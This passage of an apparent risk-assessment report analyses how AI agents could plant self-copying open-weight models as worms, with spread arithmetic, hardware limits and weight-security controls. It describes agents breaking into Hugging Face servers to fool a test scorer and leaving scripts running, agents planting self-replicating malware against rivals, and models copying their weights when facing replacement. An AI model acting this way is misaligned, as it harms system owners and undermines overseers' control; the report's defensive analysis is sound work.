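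The harness also let the worm go beyond what its model had learned in training. Guan and colleagues added three machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agent could look up public advisories, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A planted model could use advisories in the same way to exploit newly published flaws after its launcher had gone.

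This is the main way a strong launcher could change the outcome. In the example with five attempts, q only has to rise from 0.09 to just above 0.20 for decline to turn into growth. Writing software to support a weaker model is ordinary programming, which closed models are good at. How well they would do this particular job is unknown, because people built the harness for the Guan worm, and the closed agents in the Palisade tests had a ready-made one to copy.

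Notes from earlier agents can also raise the success rate. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 华尔街见闻 reports, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B tried to get another model running on unfamiliar devices. When an agent failed or got stuck, the researchers' software started a new one with its predecessor's notes, for six generations. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later ones between 61% and 84%, with no change to the model's weights. Only the installation step improved, but q rises in proportion if the other steps stay the same. If the installation rate rose from 45% to 84%, a reproduction number of 0.6 would rise to just over 1.1. An estimate based only on the first generation could therefore place a growing population below the threshold of 1.

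Changes between generations may also do harm. Guan and colleagues saw their agent rewrite its own code several times after failed attempts, and a bad change would pass to every later copy.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether Qwen3.5-9B would do better if it could consult Claude Opus 4.8 when it ran into trouble. According to 华尔街见闻, this made no difference because the small model could not come up with the right questions. This is one result with one small model, but it suggests that a launcher that stays to help would have to follow the planted model's work and step in unasked, which would send much more traffic through the launcher's provider.

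### Most machines cannot run a capable model

Few servers that an attacker can reach from the internet have enough graphics memory to run a capable model. Air and colleagues expect the share to rise as such models shrink and companies install more graphics processors. Guan and colleagues add that the two classes of processor they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years, though most are presumably in data centers that are harder to break into than the test network.

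Varied hardware seems to be less of an obstacle. In Anthropic's tests, Qwen3.5-9B got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of nine types of hardware, including a hobbyist circuit board, a Mac and a PC with a gaming processor. Such differences often cause problems for people installing models at home, and would stop a conventional worm with one fixed installation script. Zhou and Freeman regard a model's ability to work out an unfamiliar device as its main advantage over ordinary malware.

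They also tried to get around the memory limit by dividing Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, among 15 Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and costing about $55. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. The researchers set this up themselves, so the experiment shows that the hardware can run the model, but it didn't test whether an agent could set it up.

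At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. Guan and colleagues found that attacking one machine takes hundreds of requests to the model. Three hundred replies of 500 tokens each would take the 15 boxes about four and a half days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a population on such devices would double within days. Zhou and Freeman also estimated what the largest networks of hijacked devices could support, using the example of Kimwolf, which had more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) puts their combined output at only that of 40 H100s, which are data-center processors. Twenty servers of the kind that Qwen3.5-122B needs, with two processors each, would also have 40. A launcher seeking computing power would do far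 better with a few good servers, while cheap devices would mainly make the population harder to eradicate.

For now, a model that fits on one cheap device is not much use as an agent. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, gave it three rules and listed three household devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was an informal test at home, but a model that cannot stick to a list of three devices is unlikely to carry out an attack with hundreds of steps.

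The Guan worm gets around the problem by running the model on only a few machines, so an assessor should estimate the number of copies with graphics processors separately from the number of light copies on other machines. The light copies can multiply quickly, but the whole population depends on the copies with graphics processors to sustain itself.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026. They call the estimate rough, and it assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate. As of early December 2026, that date is still a few weeks away. The forecast matters less than it seems to for machines with a proper graphics processor, because Qwen3.6-27B is under that size and had already completed Palisade's three hops by May. A small model that could direct its own spread across cheap devices, without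 a larger model on a server, would be new.

### The size of the file slows each copy

The Qwen3.5-122B weights take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. More than half of the second-hop agents that found the model files never got them onto the target, and timed-out transfers were one common cause. Smaller models transfer faster, but even a compressed model with several billion parameters takes up a few gigabytes, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second needs about half an hour to send five gigabytes.

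Light copies need no weights, which is one reason the Guan worm installed its agent more reliably on ordinary machines (88%) than it installed the full package on machines with graphics processors (69%).

### Finding targets and staying long enough to use them

The value of k depends on how long a planted model survives and how many suitable machines it can find in that time. If time were the only limit, k could be much larger than five. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A planted model that makes one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts in that time and, at the pooled success rate of 8%, about 19 copies. To keep the reproduction number below one by removal alone, defenders would have to remove the average planted model within about 12 hours, or about three hours at a success rate of 33%.

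A planted model could make that many attempts only if it had that many targets, and none of the experiments tested whether it would. Even in Palisade's four-country chain, the researchers had arranged for the same name to lead to the next target each time. In the Guan network, every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could be reached from every other, and there was no security software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix a few vulnerable machines with many well-protected ones.

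The measured values of q apply to machines already known to be suitable, so k should count only such machines. A k of five may be too high for a model that needs two data-center processors and can exploit only simple flaws. It is probably too low for a light copy on a badly maintained office network. The number of suitable machines is the largest gap in the evidence, and better tests of installation will not fill it. An assessor would need a survey of how many machines with suitable processors are exposed to the internet, and how many of those have flaws that open-weight models can exploit.

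The supply of suitable machines also shrinks as planted models take them. If the models chose suitable machines at random, including ones already taken, then with a reproduction number of 1.65 they would reach about two-thirds of them before growth ended. Copies that coordinate would waste fewer attempts. In the Guan worm, each agent reserves a target before attacking it and skips machines that another copy holds. Different copies retry the machines where the first attacks failed.

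Estimates that leave out these limits are far too high. If every planted model made one copy an hour, as the time per hop in Palisade's chain would allow, one planted model would become almost 17 million in a day. This figure also assumes that no attempt fails, no one removes any copies and targets never run out. No real population could approach this upper bound, because it would soon use up the supply of suitable processors. The totals from Palisade's public spread simulator are also upper bounds unless a run allows for failed attempts, a limited stock of suitable machines and removal by defenders.

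The trials with the most realistic network were also much slower. The Guan worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, growing roughly linearly at first and then more slowly. Even this pace was probably optimistic, because the worm had a shared pool of processors, and one starting from a single captured processor would have had to wait longer for answers. Guan and colleagues point out that defenders have more time against such a worm than against a conventional one, which repeats a fixed attack at network speed, although faster hardware will shorten that time.

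Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems, which is partly good news for defenders because familiar security measures lower both k and q. Dividing a network into isolated segments reduces the number of machines that each planted model can reach, and so reduces k. Fast patching and strong passwords reduce q. 华尔街见闻 reports that the defenses Zhou and Freeman suggest include a British law against weak default passwords on smart devices. It also describes how a television box that suddenly starts sending gigabytes of data would stand out to an internet provider, which would shorten the planted model's life. These measures can contain the spread without stopping every copy, as long as each planted model produces fewer than one new copy on average.

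Removal works less well if it leaves the original flaw in place, because surviving copies can retake a cleaned machine, as Guan and colleagues note. Patching the flaw takes the machine out of the supply of targets for good, at least for attacks that use that flaw. Patching one flaw across a whole network has been enough to stop conventional worms, but it would only have slowed the Guan worm, which looked for a different weakness in each machine.

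## Judging who would start a launch

The estimates of spread take the number of launch attempts as given, but that number depends on who starts the launch. A person may order a closed-model agent to plant a model, or an agent may do it unasked. A person may also set a broad goal, such as keeping a service online, and the agent may decide to plant a model to achieve it. In that case the agent started the launch, since the person did not ask for another model and may not know it exists.

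Many unrequested launches would be harmless. For example, an agent whose provider keeps timing out might install an open-weight model on its user's server as a fallback, which is normal engineering. A launch is worrying when the agent uses a machine without permission or leaves a model running that nobody wants.

### A person who orders a launch

Someone who wants self-copying agents on other people's machines doesn't need a closed model, because an open-weight agent can attempt every step itself. A closed launcher therefore has to offer advantages that outweigh its added drawbacks.

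A closed frontier agent's main advantage as a launcher is that its first hop succeeds more often, and this advantage applies only to that hop. In the Palisade tests, Opus 4.6 got Qwen3.5-122B running in 81% of attempts, while Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% when copying itself. If the planted models' reproduction number is below one, the closed launcher makes the whole population about four times larger for the same number of initial attempts. If it is 1.65, a population started by an open-weight agent reaches the same size about three generations later.

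A person could also make up the difference with more attempts. At a 19% success rate, 81 installations take about 426 attempts. If each attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes on a machine that rents for $5 to $8 an hour, the total cost would be roughly $1,000 to $3,500. But suitable targets are scarce, and every failed break-in may alert a defender, so the rental cost understates the advantage of a high success rate. The gap between the two models would probably also be wider against well-defended machines than against Palisade's easy target.

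The drawbacks of a closed launcher come from its dependence on a provider. The model may refuse, as GPT-5.4 did in more than half of its runs, and the provider can close the account before the launch is complete. The provider also has a record of the agent's commands and an account that investigators can trace, whereas an open-weight agent on the person's own hardware leaves no such record with a provider.

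A closed model could also help by writing a better harness instead of launching the replicas. In the long run, a better harness would matter more than a better first hop, so a careful planner has good reason to keep the closed model out of the launch.

Not every attacker plans that carefully, and some accept the drawbacks of using a closed agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that divided a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards. A closed launcher would appeal most to people who lack the skill to get good results from an open-weight agent, or who have only a few difficult targets.

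There are fewer reasons to order a launch than to do ordinary hacking. Someone who plants self-copying models gives up much of their control over what happens next, so a criminal who wants money or computing power would usually prefer malware they can control. Planting makes more sense for someone who wants the agents to outlast a provider's ban, or who wants to cause damage for its own sake. Probably few people want either, but one person is enough to start a launch.

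People's reasons for choosing a closed launcher may not last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking ability of the models behind the July intrusion. Once open-weight agents succeed as often as closed ones, a person gains little from using a closed agent.

### What a model would gain by planting another

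People who expect AI agents to copy themselves usually argue from self-preservation. An agent can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so a capable agent has a reason to keep a copy running somewhere safe. This argument supports self-exfiltration much better than planting. A Qwen model planted by Claude has none of Claude's aims by default, and it would not preserve Claude if Anthropic shut Claude down. Planting is also risky for the launcher, because a clumsy planted model could draw attention to the break-in or compete for the same machines.

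A planted model could still be useful to its launcher. It could hold a machine with GPUs until another agent needed it, or continue a task after the launcher's session ended. It could also collect accounts and hardware for the launcher's own later escape. This would be a large undertaking because frontier weights are so big, and the launcher would still face the hardest part, getting its own weights out.

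Simpler tools can do most of these jobs. A short script can keep access to a machine and run commands as they arrive, and another instance of the closed model can continue the task as capably as the launcher. A planted model is the better choice only if the work needs judgment and no instance of the closed model will be available. An agent therefore has the most reason to plant a model if it expects its provider to shut down every instance and is still trying to influence what happens afterwards.

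### Whether the launcher's aims would survive

A launcher that installs a model for a purpose needs the model to stick to that purpose. The easiest method is to write the purpose into the model's instructions. Instructions can be copied exactly, but models do not always act on them in the same way. In Palisade's chains, Qwen3.5-122B refused none of the second-hop runs but most of the third-hop runs, although its weights were the same.

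A harness can reinforce the instructions by repeating them at every step and using ordinary code to check the results, as the Guan worm's harness did. This works for goals that a program can test, such as getting a server to respond. It works less well for goals that require interpretation, such as helping the launcher's successors.

The effects of further training would last longest, because training changes the weights and every later copy would inherit the change exactly. It would also be the hardest option for the launcher, which would need suitable examples, more memory than running the model takes, and time on a machine it might soon lose. The launches in the Palisade tests used only instructions and a harness.

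If every model gives its successor the original text, the seventh generation reads the same words as the first and is about as likely to follow them. But errors accumulate if each model writes its own version. If each rewrite preserves the aim 95% of the time, about 70% of lineages would still have the original aim after seven generations, the length of the longest lineages in the Guan trials. At 90%, fewer than half would.

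Selection would also shift the population toward whatever spreads fastest, regardless of what the launcher wanted. A planted model that dropped every instruction except to copy itself would have more time for copying. If its reproduction number were 1.65 and the obedient models' were 1.5, the ratio of its copies to theirs would almost double in seven generations.

Experiments on agents that adapt as they work suggest that drift is common. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), initially aligned models moved quickly toward unaligned behavior as they learned from their own results, and successful violations spread from agent to agent. Alignment training based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection. *Your Agent May Misevolve* traces similar drift to changes in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and finds it even in agents built on top models. Both studies concern the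 loss of safe behavior rather than of a launcher's aims, but those aims would probably be at least as fragile, since they would usually exist only as text.

Other agents can also redirect a model. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. A planted model is usually weaker than its launcher, so a rival agent or a defender could probably mislead it more easily.

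A launcher that considered all this would expect a planted model to follow instructions unreliably, which makes planting one less attractive. This is only partly reassuring, because any limits in those instructions, such as an order to stop after a week, would be just as likely to fail.

### Tests of whether models copy themselves unasked

In tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, some models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. These models had a strongly worded goal and had learned that they were about to be replaced. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in its trends report that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication.

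*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, looked for such behavior in everyday work. The researchers gave agents built on 21 models (counting some models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) two jobs in which an agent could respond by copying itself. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops copies of a service on command. Each agent had ten trials per job, and the instructions did not mention replication.

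In the first job, the agent had to keep its own workload at a healthy level as requests increased. Adding copies was the right solution, but three were enough, so the researchers counted the trials in which an agent made more than three. In the second job, an outside process kept removing copies of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. The researchers also counted how often the agent escaped this process by setting up a separate deployment with at least three copies.

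| Model | Too many copies, workload job | Too many copies, removal job | Escaped to a new deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
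| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 21 agents, 14 made too many copies at least once in the workload job and 11 in the removal job. But the models ranked very differently in the two jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies in the first job but did so in nine of ten trials in the second, while Qwen2.5-72B did the reverse. The results therefore can't be used to rank models by a general tendency to copy themselves.

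Zhang and colleagues also forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources in the workload job. Under this ban, o4-mini made copies in two trials, down from nine, and in three when the instructions added that failure would lead to shutdown. The researchers take this increase as a sign that survival pressure can override a constraint, but the difference is a single trial. Their figures show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies and that Claude Sonnet 4 continued to do so in all ten trials, although they write that the Claude models obeyed the ban.

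The study is only indirect evidence about launches, because the closed models made only provider-dependent copies and no agent had a reason to install a different model. Making copies also took only a routine command on a cluster where the agents had permission to work, and in the removal job it was close to what the instructions required. The study does show that some closed agents make more copies than a job needs, and that a plain prohibition does not always stop them. Such an agent might install an open-weight model if that were the easiest way to keep its service running.

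### What agents left running in 2026

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is better evidence, because the agents had real machines to exploit and nobody had told them to attack the company. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these 198.

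In the independent investigation published by METR, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scorer. The agents had already worked out the hidden strings but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed days earlier. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

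From July 11 to 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they installed a small control script on the servers so that they could keep sending commands. OpenAI's public account doesn't mention a planted model. The servers processed datasets and may have lacked suitable graphics processors, so they weren't an ideal place to launch one. The agents also had little use for a planted model while hundreds of other instances of their own model were working on the same problem.

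The agents could even hand over unfinished work. On July 9, the agent that had started the message board sent its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget. The newcomer continued the research and later coordinated hundreds of other agents. Passing on the aim was easy in this case because both agents already had the same task.

Near the end of their runs, some agents set up scripts that would post information about the scorer to the message board for others after the agents themselves had stopped. The scripts could not help the agents that set them up and might have caused those agents to fail their own tasks. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that this would be altruistic. This weakens the argument that a closed model has no reason to launch an open-weight model that would not preserve the closed model itself, because these agents were already taking risks for work that would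 continue after they stopped. However, scripts were enough for this purpose, so the agents did not need to launch a model.

The agents also took on one another's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to an internal system. Keys and code left by one model can therefore help another, even if the first never gave it instructions.

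OpenAI was slow to recognize what was happening. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert that led to a full response came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. A planted model that copied itself about once an hour, as in Palisade's four-country chain, could have gone through many generations in that time.

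Other companies' agents have also acted without permission. METR notes that agents improvised message boards in other incidents, citing the UK AI Security Institute's August report on unsanctioned behavior during its cyber tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing an open-source project's maintainer to accept malware, and Anthropic has found four incidents in its own cyber evaluation transcripts.

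Anthropic's August study shows how an ordinary assignment can lead to self-replicating code. The researchers asked three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model they tested soon treated the other agents as saboteurs. The agents locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. The agents were trying to finish their assigned job, and none planted a model. Because this was an experiment, the researchers could follow the conflict throughout. In many runs, the agents admitted what they had done and asked for a human to step in.

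In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.6 was also by far the best launcher in the Palisade tests. It therefore has both the ability to plant a model and a readiness to leave hostile code running, although no one has shown it combining the two unasked. The newer Mythos models often locked their rivals out before reaching a truce, so they were not better in every respect.

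### The more likely starter

On current evidence, a person is more likely than an agent to start a launch. Opus 4.6 carried out most of the launches that Palisade's researchers ordered, and at least one hacking group has used AI agents in a real campaign. By contrast, neither OpenAI's account of the July intrusion nor Anthropic's experiment includes an agent that planted a model without being asked.

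The lack of such a case does not mean that the risk from models is very low. If the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted independently and none had planted a model, the true rate in that situation would probably be below about 0.4% per agent. But most of them shared a model and a message board, and over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, so they should count as closer to one observation than 700. Anthropic also found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of their work the same name. If one agent decided to plant a model because it seemed useful, hundreds of others in the same situation might do the same. A launch that nobody ordered is therefore less likely, but it could begin with far more attempts.

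A person would most likely start a launch through a customer account, while an agent acting unasked is more likely to start one during a company's own research runs, where safeguards may be weaker and agents may work for days on impossible tasks. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

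Agents may come to start a larger share of closed-model launches, even if their inclination to do so stays the same. As open-weight agents improve, people will have less reason to use a closed launcher, while closed agents will become better able to carry out a launch on their own initiative. No one yet knows how inclined closed agents are to start a launch. To measure this, researchers would have to put a closed agent in a situation where planting a model would help with its task, leave the choice to the agent, and count how often it planted one.

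## Deciding what weight security still protects

Even perfect weight security would not prevent a launch, but it limits what a launch can lead to. How much it helps depends mainly on how far the closed model is ahead of models anyone can download.

### The five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses five levels from the American research organization RAND, each corresponding to a stronger kind of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff.

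| Level | Attackers a company should withstand | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard |
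| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it expects strong attackers to get through some layers. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

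Several later projects have aimed at SL5. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national program to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) translates the level into 43 controls, starting with the buildings, hardware and staff that companies must plan years ahead, with a target of 2028 or 2029. Governments have also begun to take an interest. In discussions summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants treated weight theft as a geopolitical risk because many kinds of actors could adapt or weaponize a stolen model.

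### Why limits on outgoing data work for theft

The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 40 kilobytes a second. Sending a 5-terabyte weight file at that rate would take about four years. A company could therefore cap the server's output slightly above its normal level and make theft through that server impractical.

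Some of RAND's experts called this control extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic partly supports both sides. A thief who controlled a thousand such servers could take a different part of the file from each and finish in about a day and a half. Companies also have to move weights between machines, and a cap would slow that down.

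A launch would stay far below the cap. If a closed agent wrote 100,000 tokens of commands and reasoning during a launch, about 400 kilobytes would leave the developer's servers, less than a ten-millionth of the weight file. The new machine downloads the open-weight model directly from a public library, not through the developer's network.

### Which controls affect a launch

The answer differs between a customer's agent and an agent that works inside the developer's own systems.

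| Control | Launch by a customer's agent | Launch from inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights and storing them centrally | No effect | No effect |
| Guarding the data center | No effect | No effect |
| Restricting who can read or copy the weights | No effect | No effect |
| Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during use | No effect | No effect |
| Capping outgoing data | No effect | Slows it only if the open-weight file starts inside |
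| Limiting requests per account | Very little | Very little |
| Screening requests for malicious use | Can stop it | Can stop it, if the company screens its own agents |
| Allowing only approved software and connections | No effect | Can stop it |
| Watching for insider threats | No effect | Can help, if the program covers agents |

RAND includes limits on requests per account because an attacker can try to reconstruct a model from a very large number of its answers. A launch needs far fewer requests. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds to attack one machine, and a busy programmer's coding agent might send as many in a day. Any limit that ordinary customers would tolerate would probably also allow a launch.

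Screening is more useful because it checks the agent's actions, so it applies regardless of whose weights the agent installs. It is the only control in the table that could stop a launch by a customer's agent. Such an agent usually runs on the customer's machine and the provider only returns text, so the provider can't control which other machines the agent contacts.

The developer does have some control over its own agents. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test, and the agents could attack only because they found a way out to the internet. To prevent a launch, a company has to restrict where an agent can connect, because a limit on data volume would still let the launch commands through. A company might well put Hugging Face on its list of approved sites, since many researchers download models from it, but a connection that allows downloads also carries requests outward.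 It would be safer to keep copies of approved files inside the company and give agents no outside connection.

An agent could also launch an open-weight model on the developer's own machines, which have plenty of suitable processors and may already hold the model's files. RAND's benchmarks leave a gap here. They cover research on large trained models but not smaller ones, and RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a public model. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the model secret, but a company worried about launches still has reason to track those copies, so that it knows who started each one and why it is running.

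### What an attacker would gain from stolen weights

Without weight security, the planted model could be the frontier model itself. A planted model that matched Opus 4.6's 81% success rate in the Palisade tests would make about four further copies in five attempts on average, while Qwen3.5-122B would make just under one.

That comparison overstates how well the stolen model would spread, because Opus 4.6 was installing a 119-gigabyte file. A 5-terabyte model needs more than 60 data-center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, and few machines that an attacker can break into have that many. If the stolen model found only one suitable target, it would average 0.81 copies at the same success rate and die out. A stolen frontier model might therefore spread less well than the free Qwen3.6-27B, which would average 1.65 copies with five suitable targets.

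The smaller models that closed developers sell would be easier to plant, but an attacker would gain less from them. GPT-5.4 mini scores about 149 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scores about 145, and the margins of error overlap. The leading open-weight models of spring 2026 scored as high as GPT-5.4 mini or slightly higher.

A stolen frontier model would be most useful as a persistent launcher. It could run in one rented data center and direct hundreds of small planted models, and no provider could close its account. Weight security prevents this by keeping the closed agent dependent on its developer's servers. This seems to be the strongest reason for a risk assessor to keep valuing weight security, because it applies even if frontier models remain too large to spread.

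A thief could also train away the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters and account bans. But attackers can already get unrestricted help from open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allow it to help agents develop exploits. Stealing a closed model would therefore give attackers only the capabilities that open-weight models lack.

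### How far open-weight models are behind

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the general ability of open-weight and closed models using an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

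Hacking ability matters more for a launch, and the lag seems to be longer there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

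If GLM-5.2 is as good as Opus 4.6, then since June anyone has been able to download a model as capable as Palisade's best launcher. But AISI measured hacking, while most closed-model failures in Palisade's tests came during installation. Nobody has reported a GLM-5.2 run on Palisade's task.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The difference was starker in a joint US and UK evaluation of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on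 an average of 20.

That difference probably reflects the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A lag of six to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November 2026. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, which would matter to a planted model running on an unfamiliar machine. But a good harness can make up for a weaker model. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used one to reproduce some of Mythos's findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Those models are also closed, but the result shows that the gap between models may be smaller than benchmarks suggest for someone who works on the harness.

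Models that fit on home computers are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. This is still Epoch's latest estimate for consumer hardware, and it predates Qwen3.6-27B, which completed Palisade's three-hop chain. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model would take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on such a processor, though compression might lower its success rate.

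### If the lag were three months or eighteen

Even a three-month lag can make the difference between a population that dies out and one that grows, if progress is fast in those months. The Claude models in the Palisade tests provide a rough illustration. Suppose open-weight models had been three months behind Claude in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. They would have matched Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 16% of runs. If each copy made five attempts, it would have produced an average of 0.8 further copies, compared with about four at Opus 4.6's success rate.

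But with a three-month lead, defenders would have only that long to fix what the closed model can exploit. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months. They expect a larger benefit after 6 to 12 months, when software that developers have checked with AI starts to replace older software. A three-month lead would leave time for most of the patching but not for this replacement.

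An eighteen-month lag would leave time for both. With that lag, open-weight models in February 2026 would have been at the frontier level of August 2024, and would probably have succeeded in almost none of Palisade's runs. Theft would have been the only quick way to get a capable model to plant, so weight security would have protected a great deal. Open-weight models currently lag by six to seven months in hacking, which is only just long enough for the new software to start helping.

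Keeping the lead also depends on protecting the methods behind frontier models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to these methods, which are harder to guard than weights because someone can pass them on in a short conversation. If they leaked, rivals could train comparable open-weight models sooner, and a company's weights would lose value faster, even if they were perfectly protected.

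The lag matters much less once a small open-weight model can sustain its own spread. If each copy of a model from eighteen months ago already makes more than one further copy on average, an eighteen-month lead doesn't prevent growth. Weight security would still keep planted models from obtaining a frontier model to direct them, and from attacking targets that only a frontier model can break into. Whoever secures the machines would have to stop the spread itself.

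### What experts expected from closed release

GovAI's study of data-destroying worms comes closest to estimating what keeping a model closed is worth. Halstead and Righetti multiplied the chance that different kinds of attackers could build such a worm by the chance that they would release it and by the likely damage. Their survey of experts and forecasters had 17 to 21 respondents per wave.

Survey respondents considered a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop a very powerful exploit within three months. By default, they assumed open weights and no safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the estimate without further AI progress. The median forecaster put it at 15%, about three times the forecasters' own baseline. The risk model implied an extra $1 billion to $10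 billion in expected damage each year from the first major worm.

Respondents then compared open release with two alternatives. In one, the model stays closed, refuses to help with exploits and has SL2 protection for its weights. In the other, four large software companies and three bug-hunting organizations get an unrestricted version four months before the weights are released to everyone. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected each policy to lower the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some thought the effect would be small.

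The respondents' reasons are more informative than the medians. They expected safeguards to hinder mainly less skilled attackers, and many worried that sophisticated groups would steal the weights, strip out the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. SL2 is too weak to rule out such theft, so better weight security should make closed release look better than it did in the survey. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough to fix so many flaws, and some thought the later open release would cancel the benefit.

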